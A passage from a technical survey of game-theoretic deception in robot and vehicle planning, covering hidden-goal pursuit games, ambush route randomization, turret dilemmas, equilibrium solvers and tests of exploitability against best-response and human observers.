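This matters for judging the solver of Ghimire and colleagues, which trains networks to estimate the value at every state and belief. Across 50 simulated games of 10 steps each, its planner revealed the target at 0.60 seconds on average, with a spread of 0.06. The planner had clearly learned to hide the target, but a delay of that size can lose more than a quarter of the benefit of hiding it.

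They compared the solver with several general methods. In a one-step version of the game, methods that choose from a fixed set of controls needed more computation as the set grew from 16 to 144, while the solver's computation was unaffected. In a four-step version, the solver's controls were much closer to the exact ones than those of Deep CFR, a neural-network form of counterfactual regret minimization, or JPSPG, a method for continuous controls. Deep CFR had only 9 or 16 controls to choose from, which probably accounts for part of its error.

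Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Given 100 discrete controls, two common methods, PPO and MMD, failed to find the equilibrium, and a third, R-NaD, came closer. A network that could place its own small set of controls found the equilibrium accurately.

| Problem | Method | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexner, 4 steps, all states | Theirs | A100 GPU | 17 hours |
| Hexner, 4 steps, all states | JPSPG | A100 GPU | 24 hours |
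| Hexner, 4 steps, all states | Deep CFR, 9 or 16 controls | A100 GPU | 29 or 34 hours |
| Hexner, 10 steps, all states | Theirs, without and with multigrid | H100 GPU | 27.6 and 10.9 hours |
| Hexner, 16 steps, all states | Theirs, without and with multigrid | H100 GPU | 46.2 and 17.8 hours |
| Hexner, 10 steps, one start | Theirs, whole tree | M1 Pro laptop | 5 minutes |
| Football, 10 steps, one start | Theirs, whole tree | M1 Pro laptop | 30 minutes |

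Multigrid saves time by correcting part of the error on a coarser set of time steps. Even with it, the strategies still approach the true equilibrium only as the steps become shorter, and the work needed to guarantee a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Solving from a single known start is far faster because the program then needs only the 1,024 paths of the tree.

### A football play with 22 players

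In the football game, the attacking team is the planner, and it hides whether it has chosen a run or a throw. In a run, the team wants the running back to get as far upfield as possible without drifting sideways. In a throw, it wants any one of its players to get as far upfield as possible. The 22 players are points that accelerate in a plane. When opponents come close, their velocities blend and they lose some of their ability to accelerate. This represents a tackle without a sudden jump, which would break the theory's assumptions.

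The ordinary tree would have 10⁴⁴⁰ paths even if each component of each player's acceleration had just 10 possible values. Ghimire and colleagues solved the attackers' side of the game on the reduced tree in half an hour. In the solution, the attackers hide the play for 0.5 seconds, then either push through the middle or fake and then go wide.

The paper compares the 0.5 seconds with a coaching estimate that a play becomes clear after about one second. That estimate is about twice as long, and the model leaves out the flight of the ball, so the comparison is weak support for the model as a description of football. The result is better evidence that the method can handle a large team. The estimated exploitability fell during the computation but didn't reach zero. When either team switched to its best response, the trajectories looked much the same, although similar trajectories don't guarantee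 similar payoffs.

### Re-solving during play

Half an hour of computation is acceptable when preparing a play in advance, but too long for a drone that must replan after a gust pushes it off course. In *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, Ghimire and colleagues return to games with linear motion and quadratic costs, where they can separate the choice of how much to reveal from the choice of controls. An outer calculation sets how much each movement should reveal, expressed as a probability for each type at each branch of the tree. Given these probabilities, an inner calculation uses Riccati equations to find the best controls exactly. The program then adjusts the probabilities in the direction that lowers the planner's cost, and repeats both calculations.

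This method solved the 10-step Hexner game in under a minute, compared with five minutes for the football method, and recovered the revelation time of about 0.5.

Their second test is a drone that has to land in one of two zones while an adversary tries to reach the same zone. The two types weight errors in the two directions differently, so the best time to reveal the zone depends on where the players are and what the adversary believes. In 1,600 runs with random disturbances to the adversary's velocity, solving the rest of the game again at every step gave the drone a lower cost than following the original plan, by 0.105 on average (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123). The standard deviation was 0.366, so the original plan probably did better in many individual runs.

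Each new solution took 72 milliseconds on average, which fits within a step of 100 milliseconds. But the standard deviation was 60 milliseconds, so some solutions probably took longer than that. The method also covers only the planner, because the quadratic structure is less useful in the observer's dual game.

### When hiding creates a dilemma

All these solvers start from a prior and compute a best plan. Shishika and colleagues use no prior, and ask which starting positions let a player with a secret force the opponent to guess. In their turret game, the secret is whether the two attackers are both slow or both fast. The attackers can hide it by moving the same way whichever type they are and never exceeding the slow speed.

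With the circle's radius as the unit of length, the turret turns at up to 1 radian per unit of time. It can be sure of catching a lone attacker with top speed v at distance r if the angle between them is at most

F(r) − F(1), where F(r) = √((r/v)² − 1) − arccos(v/r).

For an attacker at distance 2 with a top speed of 0.7, this is 1.24 radians, or 71 degrees. If the attacker's top speed is 0.2, the turret can catch it from any direction.

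With two attackers, Shishika and colleagues prove that the attackers can create a dilemma if three conditions hold:

- The turret could catch both attackers if they were slow, but only one if they were fast.
- To catch both slow attackers, it has to turn towards one of them first, but the fast attacker it can be sure of catching is the other one.
- There is no direction in which the turret could point and be sure of catching either fast attacker, and none from which it could catch both slow attackers in either order.

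The attackers then move at the slow speed but take the headings that fast attackers would take. At first, the turret can turn so that it could still catch either two slow attackers or one fast one. The range of directions that allows this shrinks and disappears before the turret can catch anyone, so it has to give up one option without knowing the attackers' speed. If it guesses wrong, one more attacker gets through than under full information. The attackers risk nothing by hiding their speed, because they can still get as many through as they could have guaranteed without hiding it.

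To measure how much the attackers gain by hiding their speed, suppose they are fast with probability q. If the turret tries to catch both, 2q attackers get through on average, and if it settles for one, exactly 1 does. If the turret knew their speed, q would get through on average. Hiding the speed therefore lets through an average of q or 1 − q extra attackers, whichever is smaller. As in the two-goal allocation game, the gain is proportional to the probability of the less likely type.

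The dilemma can disappear if there is a range of directions from which the turret could catch either fast attacker. Once it points within that range, it can turn first towards the attacker it would choose if both were slow, and still be sure of catching one if they are fast. Attackers that hide their speed can close the range only at a limited rate. If the range extends an angle w on either side of its centre, the turret can get there in time if its angle from the centre is at most

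w × (fast speed / slow speed).

With speeds of 0.3 and 0.7 and w = 20 degrees, a turret that starts within about 47 degrees of the centre can catch as many attackers as it could if it knew their speed, so hiding the speed does not help the attackers.

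## Changing what each side knows and sees

In most of the games so far, one side had a secret and the other saw every move, so randomizing controlled what the watching side learned. Randomizing has other uses when the opponent sees nothing, when both sides have secrets, or when each side sees things the other doesn't.

### An opponent that sees nothing

In an ambush game, both sides know the planner's start and goal. The ambusher picks a spot before the journey and sees none of it. The planner cannot manipulate the ambusher's belief about the goal, but it can randomize its route so that the ambusher cannot be sure where to wait.

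Boidot and Feron (2012), in *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments*, find the planner's strategy with a linear program. Let p(i, j) be the probability that the planner takes the road from node i to node j, and α(j) the planner's loss if it meets an ambush at j. The program minimizes z subject to

z ≥ α(j) × (the sum of p(i, j) over all roads into j), for every node j.

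The probabilities leaving the start must add up to 1, and the total probability entering each intermediate node must equal the total leaving it. The ambusher gets z on average from its best single spot, so the smallest possible z is the value of the game. The dual values of the node constraints are the ambusher's probabilities.

Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016), in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, give an example with seven nodes. The planner goes from node 1 to node 2, 3 or 4, then to node 5 or 6, and finally to node 7. It loses 1 each time it is ambushed. The planner picks each of the first three roads with probability 1/3, then picks node 5 or node 6 with probability 1/2 each. The ambusher chooses between the same two nodes with equal probability, and the value of the game is 1/2.

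Suppose instead that an ambush at node 5 causes a loss of 2. If the planner passes through node 5 with probability x, the program requires z ≥ 2x and z ≥ 1 − x. The best choice is x = 1/3, which gives z = 2/3. The ambusher waits at node 5 with probability 1/3 and at node 6 with probability 2/3, so the planner's average loss is 2/3 on either route.

When the planner loses 1 in any ambush, Boidot and colleagues prove that the value of the game is 1/κ, where κ is the smallest number of intermediate nodes whose removal cuts the start off from the destination. κ is also the largest number of routes, no two of which share an intermediate node. The planner picks one of κ such routes at random, and the ambusher picks one of the κ bottleneck nodes. A new road therefore doesn't help the planner if it leads to the same bridge as the old one. The program can also handle ambushes that cover a whole area,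 as in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments* (2014), by constraining the probability that the route enters the area.

An ambush game often has many optimal strategies, and the software determines which one the planner gets. On a network with eight nodes, Boidot and Feron tried two standard algorithms. Interior-point gave a strategy that used seven routes, and simplex gave one that used three. They prefer using more routes because they consider it more deceptive. Both strategies have the same guarantee against the ambusher in the model, but using more routes can help if the ambusher sees more than the model allows. In the seven-node example, the planner could also get 1/2 by tossing a coin between the routes 1–2–5–7 and 1–3–6–7, but an ambusher who saw the first move would then catch it every time. If the planner chose between nodes 5 and 6 by a separate coin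 toss, that ambusher would catch it only half the time.

Boidot and Feron also compared random routes with two fixed ones on a larger map:

| Planner | Average length | Chance of ambush on the first trip | Chance once the ambusher knows the strategy | Expected loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random routes** | 89.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| **Shortest route** | 31.24 | 0.33 | 1 | 5.99 |
| **Low-risk route** | 40.87 | 0.33 | 1 | 6.43 |

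The chance of ambush is the same for all three on the first trip, so the benefit of randomizing comes from repetition. The random routes are long because the program ignores distance. Minimizing 0.99z + 0.01 × (expected length) instead reduced the average length to 33.14. This made the routes less safe, but Boidot and Feron don't say by how much.

### Scouting flights and hidden sensors

*Randomized Path Planning with Deceptive Strategies* (Root, De Mot and Feron, 2005) made an early link between random routes and deception. In it, drones must inspect a convoy's route before the convoy sets off. The opponent can see the drones and forms a belief about the route by estimating how likely each road is to be on it. It then sets an ambush at the likeliest road if that road's probability is high enough.

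Their planner cuts the real route and several decoy routes into fragments, then has the drones fly over them in random order and in either direction. It generates many such plans and keeps the one in which the time the opponent would see a drone correlates least with the drone's distance along a route. In one test with two drones, 10 seconds of computation produced 665,811 candidate plans, of which 6,279 met the limits on battery life and spacing.

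If the drones can cover every possible route, the opponent learns nothing from where they fly. If they can't, the flights reveal some information, because the drones must inspect all of the real route but can skip parts of the others. Root and colleagues' method relies on the opponent missing some flights and not knowing how far the drones can fly. It is a set of sensible rules rather than an equilibrium, so it has no guarantee against an opponent who knows how it works.

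The defender can also use deception. In Salmerón (2011), *Deception Tactics for Network Interdiction*, a defender places visible checkpoints, concealed sensors and decoys, and travellers choose routes according to what they see. Suppose a traveller would have a 90% chance of getting through on either of two roads. The defender puts a fake camera on the first, which appears to lower the chance to 50%, and a hidden sensor on the second, which lowers it to 40%. A traveller who believes the camera is real takes the second road and gets through 40% of the time, while one who knows the trick takes the first and gets through 90% of the time.

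Salmerón tests the defender's plan against several kinds of traveller, including a sceptical one that removes a random road from its preferred route and plans again. He doesn't solve for an equilibrium, but he notes that if the two sides chose simultaneously, both would need mixed strategies.

### Secrets on both sides

In the game with changing road costs, the planner can hide its goal while the observer hides which changes it can make to the map. In Rostobaya and colleagues' main example, the planner heads for goal 1 with probability 0.6 and goal 2 with probability 0.4. The observer is again type 1 with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.2.

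Each side has a belief about the other's type and updates it by Bayes' rule when the other acts. A side's own actions don't change its belief. Leaving the map unchanged counts as an action, so it can be evidence too. Both sides see every action, so each can work out what the other believes.

#### Solving a game with no fixed end

The solution method, which starts with a small game and keeps adding best responses, is called Extensive-Form Double Oracle. It was designed for games with a finite tree, but a planner on a graph could wander forever. Rostobaya and colleagues therefore give each side a default strategy for any position that the small game doesn't cover:

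- The planner heads for its goal by the route that would be shortest if every road had its highest possible cost.
- The observer leaves the map as it is.

If the observer tries something new, the planner goes to its goal and the game ends. If the planner tries something new, the map stops changing, and the planner's best response is to finish by a shortest path. Each tree is therefore finite, and counterfactual regret minimization can solve the small game.

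Rostobaya and colleagues also prove that the procedure stops. Every road costs at least some amount c, and the planner's expected cost under the strategies involved never exceeds some bound B, so very long journeys must be unlikely. New actions after step T can therefore change the payoff by at most 2B²/(cT), which falls below any chosen tolerance once T is large enough. The proof gives little indication of how fast the procedure runs. With B = 100 and c = 1, T would have to be 20,000 to bring this limit down to 1, and they report no running times.

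#### How the two sides play

When only the planner has a secret and the observer is known to be type 1, both types of planner randomize between two approaches:

| | Approach that suits goal 1 | Approach that suits goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner bound for goal 1** | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| **Planner bound for goal 2** | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| **Observer's belief in goal 1 afterwards** | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Each type sometimes imitates the other, whereas in the allocation game only the likelier type randomizes. Until the routes to the two goals split, the observer's belief stays near 0.6 in most cases, and the observer has to choose at random between two changes to the map. The planner's average cost is 14.51, compared with 19.6 if it announced its goal.

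When both sides have secrets, the game goes as follows:

1. A planner bound for goal 1 takes an upper road with probability 0.44. This reveals its goal, and from then on only the observer has a secret.
2. Otherwise it takes a lower road, as every planner bound for goal 2 does. The observer's belief in goal 1 is then (0.6 × 0.56)/(0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4), or about 0.46.
3. On the lower road, both types of observer first make the same change to the map, so the planner learns nothing.
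4. At the next change, type 2 makes one that type 1 could also make. Type 1 randomizes between that change and one that only type 1 can make.
5. Type 2 later makes a change that only it can make. If the planner gets far enough without seeing this change, it knows the observer is type 1.

The planner hides its goal by randomizing, and type 1's randomizing makes type 2 harder to identify. Neither side needs to hide its next move, because they take turns and see every move. If neither side had private information, neither would need to randomize.

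The version without secrets comes from *Multi-Robot Coordination Induced in an Adversarial Graph-Traversal Game* (2024), where the planner controls several robots. Rostobaya and colleagues show that their game can also include a team by treating it as one planner whose position lists every robot's location. The number of positions grows quickly with each added robot, and three robots on 12 nodes already have 12³ = 1,728.

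#### What each secret is worth

The planner's average cost depends on which secrets remain:

| | Observer's type announced | Observer's type secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner's goal announced** | 18.76 | 20.3 |
| **Planner's goal secret** | 14.7 | 18.41 |

Hiding its goal reduces the planner's loss by 4.06 (22%) if the observer has no secret, but by only 1.89 (9%) if the observer has one. The observer's secret increases the planner's loss by 1.54 (8%) if the observer knows the goal and by 3.71 (25%) if it doesn't. The planner's secret is therefore worth 2.17 less when both sides have secrets than when only one does, and the observer's is worth 2.17 more.

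These two changes are always equal and opposite because both are calculated from the same four numbers. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that, in percentage terms, if one side's secret is worth more in the two-sided game than on its own, the other side's is worth less. This result also follows from arithmetic alone and holds for any four positive values, so it can't be used to predict which side will benefit.

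Rostobaya and colleagues also try to measure how deceptive each side's two-sided strategy is. They use the planner's strategy in the game where the observer's type is announced, and let the observer respond as well as it can. The planner does 0.32 better than if it played as though its goal were known. In the corresponding test, the observer does 0.67 worse. They conclude that the observer puts more of its effort into countering deception than the planner does.

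The test can't really show this. A two-sided strategy ignores the announcement, so the opponent's best response is the same as in the two-sided game. With exact equilibrium strategies, the planner would gain 18.76 − 18.41 = 0.35 and the observer would lose the same amount. The observer's larger loss more likely means that its computed strategy is exploitable by about 0.3.

### Many agents with hidden types

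With more than two agents, their interests need not be opposed, and each has to form beliefs about all the others. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models any number of robots that keep their types secret over a fixed number of stages. Everyone sees the robots' positions, but random disturbances affect their movement.

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each robot would have to plan for how every belief might change at every later stage. Huang and Zhu consider this too hard to compute in general, so they use a simpler concept in which the robots plan at each stage as if all beliefs will stay the same until the end. The robots then make one move, update their beliefs from what they see, and plan again. With linear motion and quadratic costs, this gives a deterministic formula for each robot's control.

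This simplification is a serious drawback for studying deception because a robot that treats beliefs as fixed can't choose a movement to influence what others will believe later. Any incentive to mislead therefore has to come from somewhere else.

In Huang and Zhu's main example, an evading drone has 40 stages to reach one of two harbours, labelled Normandy and Calais, while a pursuing drone tries to finish close to it. The evader first heads for the midpoint between the harbours and turns towards its real target about halfway through. It does so because Huang and Zhu built ambiguity into its cost function, which penalises distance from each harbour about equally until the last stage. The example therefore shows how a pursuer should deal with an ambiguous route, but not whether ambiguity is the evader's best choice.

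Applied over many stages, Bayes' rule gives the pursuer's belief b in the real harbour as

b = 1 / (1 + (1/b₀ − 1) × r₁ × r₂ × …),

where b₀ is its initial belief, and each r is the probability of an observed position if the evader were bound for the wrong harbour, divided by the probability if it were bound for the real one. If b₀ is 0.1 and five observations in a row have r = 1/2, the belief rises to 1/(1 + 9/32), or about 0.78. The order of the observations doesn't matter. Because of the disturbances, every position is possible for both types, so the belief never quite reaches 1. The noise helps to hide the goal here, and neither drone hides anything by randomizing.

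A pursuer that learned in this way ended up near the evader even when its initial belief was badly wrong. Huang and Zhu compared it with two others, one that copied the evader's path one stage late and one that waited until it was sure of the harbour. Both also finished close to the evader, but at a much higher cost. Copying had a lower cost than waiting only if the harbour became clear after stage 34. A pursuer in this example should therefore act on an uncertain belief rather than wait.

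The pursuer can also keep its manoeuvrability secret. A less manoeuvrable pursuer gained by making the evader believe at the start that it was highly manoeuvrable, but a highly manoeuvrable one didn't gain by pretending to be less so. If the two types were too similar, the evader couldn't tell them apart within 40 stages.

Since the game isn't zero-sum, learning can help both sides. When the pursuer initially gave the real harbour a probability above about 0.65, updating that belief lowered both players' costs. Huang and Zhu define a "price of deception", roughly the robots' combined cost with all types known divided by their combined cost with types hidden. This ratio can exceed 1, in which case secrecy makes the group better off overall.

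### What a strategy has to remember

When one side knows everything the other knows and more, it can always work out the other's belief. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* shows that such a game has a value if one player has complete information. That player has an equilibrium strategy that depends on the shared history only through the common belief, which is the probability of each possible situation given what both sides have seen. As in the earlier methods, a planner with complete information can remember its goal, its position and the observer's belief instead of its whole route, while the less informed side keeps a list of guarantees against each type.

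If the observer sees only part of the journey, the planner may need to hide its goal and its route together. Suppose the planner passes a last visible junction, from which two unseen roads lead to each of two equally likely goals. The observer can block one of the four roads. Its chance of picking the right one is:

| | Planner always uses the same road to each goal | Planner tosses a coin between the roads |
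|---|---|---|
| **Goal known** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Goal hidden** | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Here the coin toss hides the route, and the planner hides its goal by reaching the junction in the same way whichever goal it has. If that required a detour for one goal, the planner might have to randomize earlier in the journey too, and randomizing would then hide both the route and the goal.

#### Beliefs about beliefs

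The problem is harder when each side has seen something the other hasn't. Suppose the prior probability of goal 1 is 0.6, and the planner turns towards its real goal at a fork where the observer has a camera. The camera works half the time, and the planner can't tell whether it worked. If the real goal is goal 1, the observer's belief in goal 1 is either 1 or 0.6, and the planner considers these equally likely. The planner therefore needs a belief about the observer's belief to choose its next move. If the planner might have noticed whether the camera was on, the observer needs a belief about that belief, and so on without end.

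The two sides can avoid following this chain if they agree on the probabilities of everything that either might know privately. In the simple version of the example, these are:

| | Camera worked | Camera failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal 1** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Goal 2** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both sides can calculate this table, and each narrows it using its private information. A planner heading for goal 1 keeps the first row. An observer whose camera failed keeps the second column and so believes with probability 0.6 that the planner is heading for goal 1. Every belief about a belief follows from the same table, so a strategy can be a rule that assigns a move to each combination of table and private fact.

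*Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* handles the general case by constructing two virtual games that have the same value as the original. If the original has no value, the method still gives bounds on what each side can guarantee. But the shared table can become very large. If each side makes ten private yes-or-no observations, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations for each goal.

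Another approach is to limit how far each side reasons about the other's reasoning. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a convoy commander considers two kinds of adversary. Type 0 reduces the payoff of her best option. Type 1 expects her to anticipate this, so it reduces the payoff of her second-best option. She doesn't know which type she faces, so she updates her estimate from the costs and payoffs she encounters.

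For example, say her two best options are worth 10 and 9, and the adversary can take 4 from one of them. If she gives type 0 probability π, the options are worth 10 − 4π and 9 − 4(1 − π) on average. She should take the first if π is below 5/8 and the second if it is above.

An adversary who knows this rule and her estimate can predict her choice and reduce the payoff of the option she is about to take, so she gets at most 6. Reasoning one level further would only give the adversary a new rule to exploit. In equilibrium, she tosses a coin to choose between the two options, and the adversary reduces the payoff of the better one with probability 5/8. She then gets 7.5 on average, and neither side gains by working out what the other expects.

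## Testing a strategy against other opponents

A solver can return a bad strategy because of a bug, too few rounds of fictitious play, a poorly trained network or a list of routes that leaves out an important one. Playing the two computed strategies against each other may expose none of these faults. A better test is to play each strategy against an opponent that knows it and plays a best response.

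### Checking a claimed equilibrium

1. Fix the observer's strategy and find the cheapest route for each type of planner, searching every route the rules allow. The average of these costs, weighted by the prior, is what the observer can guarantee.
2. Fix the planner's strategy and find the observer's best response to it. The average cost is then the most the planner can lose.
3. Subtract the first number from the second. The result is the duality gap, which bounds the error in the same way as for fictitious play.

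The second graph has direct roads of 5 and 5.5 and a junction A that is 2 from the start and 4 from each goal. In equilibrium, the goal-1 type goes via A with probability 2/3, the observer guards goal 1 on the road to A with probability 1/2, and the value is 5.0. Suppose a program stops early and returns 0.6 and 0.45 for these two probabilities. Against this observer, the goal-1 type can lower its cost to 4.9 and the goal-2 type to 5.1, a weighted average of 4.98. Against this planner, the observer can raise the average cost to 5.04. The value therefore lies between 4.98 and 5.04. Testing the two strategies only against each other gives an average cost of 5.004, which is so close to 5.0 that both look more accurate than they are.

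The check depends on how well the search finds best responses, because a better-trained opponent might beat a strategy that another trained opponent could not. On a graph, an exact search is often possible. Against an observer that follows the progress rule, the planner needs only a shortest-path search that tracks the planner's position and how close it has come to the likelier goal. Against a planner that draws from a known set of routes, the observer adds up the probability of each goal for every partial route and guards the more probable goal.

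### Why a tie proves little

When an equilibrium strategy mixes several plans, each of those plans does equally well against the equilibrium opponent. On the second graph, sending both types via A costs 5.0 against the equilibrium observer, the same as the equilibrium mixture, but 5.2 against an observer that knows the plan.

Pan and colleagues found the same kind of tie when they tested their four-by-four grid solution. In that game the defender knows which asset is real, and the traveller wants the defender's payoff to be low. They first replaced the traveller's strategy:

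| Traveller | Against the equilibrium defender | Against a defender that knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | −16.68 | −16.68 |
| **Shortest route to the likelier asset** | −16.68 | −16 |
| **Random moves** | −8.32 | not reported |
| **Shortest route to the less likely asset** | −0.85 | 1 |

Heading for the likelier asset ties because the equilibrium defender's first placement either leaves the traveller almost sure of that asset or makes it indifferent between the two. But a traveller that always goes there ignores the placements, so a defender that knows this has no reason to mislead it and puts every unit at the real asset. The defender then averages 0.8 × (4 − 25) + 0.2 × 4 = −16. The same reasoning gives 0.2 × (6 − 25) + 0.8 × 6 = 1 in the last row.

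They then replaced the defender's strategy, with these results in the middle column:

| Defender | Against the equilibrium traveller | Against a traveller that knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | −16.68 | −16.68 |
| **Always the real asset** | −16.68 | −20.6 |
| **Always asset 1, the likelier one** | −16.76 | −16.8 |
| **Always asset 0** | −16.80 | −19.2 |
| **Random placements** | −16.85 | −18 |
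| **Always the decoy** | −16.88 | −25 |

Pan and colleagues also report the −20.6. The figures below it follow from the rules of the game. For example, if the defender always picks asset 1, the traveller goes straight there, and the defender averages 0.8 × (4 − 25) = −16.8.

A defender that always reinforces the real asset does as well as the equilibrium strategy, but its first unit reveals which asset is real. The traveller has to make its first move before seeing that unit, but it loses nothing by this because the shortest routes to the two assets can share their first three moves. The defender therefore gets the full-information value.

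The middle column does not reliably show how exploitable a strategy is. Always guarding asset 1 scores worse there than always guarding the real asset, yet a traveller that knows the strategy can reduce the defender's payoff to only 0.12 below the value of the game. Since secrecy is worth 3.92 in this example, a defender could get 3.8 of that without randomizing.

Differences as small as those in the middle column are also hard to measure by simulation. The payoff of a single game has a standard deviation of about 10, so an average over 10,000 simulated games has a standard error of about 0.1. Calculating the expected payoffs directly from the game tree avoids this sampling error.

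### Tests on grids with obstacles

Rostobaya and colleagues tested their equilibrium planner against an observer that uses the inference formula of Dragan and colleagues. This observer always guards the goal that the formula favours, choosing goal 1 in a tie. On a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the planner's costs were:

| | Equilibrium observer | Formula observer |
|---|---|---|
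| **Goal-1 type** | 15 | 8.33 |
| **Goal-2 type** | 6 | 15 |
| **Average** | 11.4 | 11 |

The averages differ by only 0.4, but a planner could gain much more than that by exploiting the formula. The equilibrium planner sends the goal-1 type on two routes, which cost 15 and 5 against the formula. A planner that knew about the formula could always send that type on the second route, which would lower its average to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9, even if the goal-2 type changed nothing. The observer therefore risks losing at least 2.4 by relying on the formula.

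On their 20-by-20 grids with random obstacles, Rostobaya and colleagues also compared the equilibrium routes with ambiguous and exaggerated ones. Against the equilibrium observer, the equilibrium routes did best, followed by the ambiguous routes and then the exaggerated ones. The difference comes from the goal-2 type, because the goal-1 type does equally well against this observer on every route that avoids the decoy. Exaggeration easily takes the goal-2 type too far out of its way.

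On grids without obstacles, the formula observer made the same placements as the equilibrium observer, so it did exactly as well. Testing only on these grids would not have revealed any flaw in the formula.

An example shows how obstacles can raise or lower the value of information. Suppose the planner starts at cell (0, 0), the likelier goal is at (7, 3) and the other is at (3, 7), with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Consider three maps:

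| Map | Steps to each goal | Steps the routes can share | Cost with the goal hidden | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No obstacles** | 10 | 6 | 7.6 | 24% |
| **Obstacles along the diagonal from (1, 1) to the far corner** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| **Two walls with a single gap at (5, 5)** | 14 | 10 | 10 | 29% |

The diagonal forces the planner to choose a side with its first step. The gap forces both types to travel together for longer.

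The planner's loss is 10 on both maps with obstacles, even though secrecy is worth nothing on one and 29% on the other. A high value of information therefore doesn't mean that a map is good for the planner.

### Responding to an unexpected move

Bayes' rule does not define the observer's belief after a move that neither type of planner would make. The observer still has to respond, and a poorly chosen response can break the equilibrium.

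Suppose the road to A on the second graph has length 3. Both types should then go direct, so the observer never expects to see the planner head for A. Let q be the probability that it guards goal 1 if this happens. The goal-1 type will stay on its direct road only if

3q + 4 ≥ 5, so q ≥ 1/3,

and the goal-2 type will stay on its own only if

3(1 − q) + 4 ≥ 5.5, so q ≤ 1/2.

The observer therefore has to randomize after a move that should never happen. If it uses its prior of 0.6 and puts all 3 units at goal 1, a planner heading for goal 2 can go via A and lose 4 instead of 5.5. The progress rule gives q = 1/3, so the observer of Rostobaya and colleagues is safe even though its belief is undefined.

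Another way to handle the undefined belief is to assume that players occasionally make mistakes, for example that each type goes to A by accident on 1% of trips. If nobody went there on purpose, the observer would keep its belief of 0.6 and guard goal 1, which would tempt the goal-2 type to go via A. In equilibrium, the goal-2 type goes via A on 1.5% of trips, which brings the belief to 1/2. The observer then guards goal 1 with probability 1/2, which makes the goal-2 type indifferent between going via A and not.

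In the linear program of Pan and colleagues, the risk comes from the defender's own mistakes. The program assigns equal probabilities at positions its solution never reaches, so a defender that misplaced a unit through a fault would place its remaining units at random, even if a much better plan was available. A thorough test should therefore also start from positions the solution never reaches.

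### Predictable randomness and repeated trips

A mixed strategy protects the planner only if the observer can't predict the draw. Suppose a planner bound for goal 1 on the second graph follows a fixed schedule, going via A on two days out of three. The frequencies are right, but an observer that works out the schedule knows which plan applies each day. On those two days, both types would go via A, and the average cost is 5.2. On the third day, only the goal-2 type would go via A, and the cost is 5.4. The overall average is about 5.27, which is worse for the planner than the 5.2 it would cost to announce its goal.

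If the goal is chosen at random for each trip, the planner should make a new random draw each time. Even an observer that learns the probabilities perfectly can't raise the average above the value of the game.

If the goal stays the same across trips, drawing a new route for each trip can reveal it. Suppose the observer sees only the first road of each trip, never the arrival. A planner with goal 2 always goes via A, and one with goal 1 does so with probability 2/3. The observer's belief in goal 1 is 0.5 after one trip via A, 0.4 after two, and about 0.16 after five. A single direct trip proves that the planner has goal 1. The planner can avoid these further changes in belief by drawing once and repeating that route, which keeps the belief at 0.5 however many times it goes via A. Anyone testing a strategy for repeated use therefore has to specify whether the goal changes between trips and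 what the observer learns after each one.

In Cao and colleagues' study, the learning observer finds out the real goal after every trip. They plotted how similar each planner's routes were to one another. The planner that only reacted to the observer's last prediction kept taking similar routes, while the routes of the planner that anticipated the observer's learning fell into separate groups. This variety made its routes slightly longer.

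That planner did about as well as the reactive planner when it considered only one trip at a time, and looking too many trips ahead made it slow to adapt. Cao and colleagues didn't test a planner that draws from an equilibrium mixture, so their results don't show whether such a planner would lose its advantage against a learning observer.

### Opponents who don't optimize

Equilibrium play is safe against weak opponents but may miss gains. Against a traveller that always heads for the less likely asset, Pan and colleagues' equilibrium defender gets 1.85 less than it would by putting every unit at the real asset.

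Exploiting a weak opponent is risky, as the second graph illustrates. Suppose the observer always guards goal 2 when the planner heads for A. The planner's equilibrium strategy still has a cost of 5.0. The planner could reduce this to 4.6 by sending the goal-1 type via A and the goal-2 type directly to its goal. But if the observer learned of this plan and responded optimally, the cost would rise to 5.8.

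The planner can also compromise by using the exploiting plan with probability w and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. Its cost is then 5 − 0.4w if the observer keeps making the same mistake, and 5 + 0.8w if the observer knows the mixture and responds optimally. With w = 1/4, the planner gains 0.1 in the first case and loses 0.2 in the second. It should exploit the observer only if it thinks the observer is more than twice as likely to keep making the mistake as to respond optimally.

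### People as observers

Most experiments with people test one-sided deception. A participant watches a route and guesses the goal, but has nothing to guard and loses nothing by guessing wrong.

Savas and colleagues ran two such studies online. In the first, 320 people each saw part of a route on a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles and two possible goals, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The routes came from four planning methods and were shown up to the 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% point, with 20 people for each combination of method and stopping point.

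The exaggerated route from Savas and colleagues' method caused wrong guesses about 10 times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as a route from Dragan and colleagues' method. Dragan and colleagues' method improves a path in small steps and can get stuck on a mediocre one when there are obstacles. Going to the decoy first also worked well, and both this route and the exaggerated one misled people up to the halfway point. The degrees of freedom reported for this study's statistical tests fit the second study instead, so the ratios are safer to rely on than the test values.

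The second study had 240 participants, four possible goals and three methods. The new method again fooled people more often than going to the nearest decoy first, but this was a weak comparison because the decoy-first route on this map was the same as the shortest route. The new method had no significant advantage over the method of Dragan and colleagues on people's first guesses. It did better only when participants also named a second choice, in that they were more likely to miss the real goal both times.

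People may also be worse at identifying a planner's goal than the algorithms that planners try to deceive. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), participants were less accurate overall than a simple goal-recognition algorithm, even when the route was honest. Their guesses were close to chance after 25% of the route, and the deceptive routes still misled them at 75%. Deception worked better with five possible goals than with three. A planner tested only on people could therefore seem more deceptive than it would be against an algorithm.

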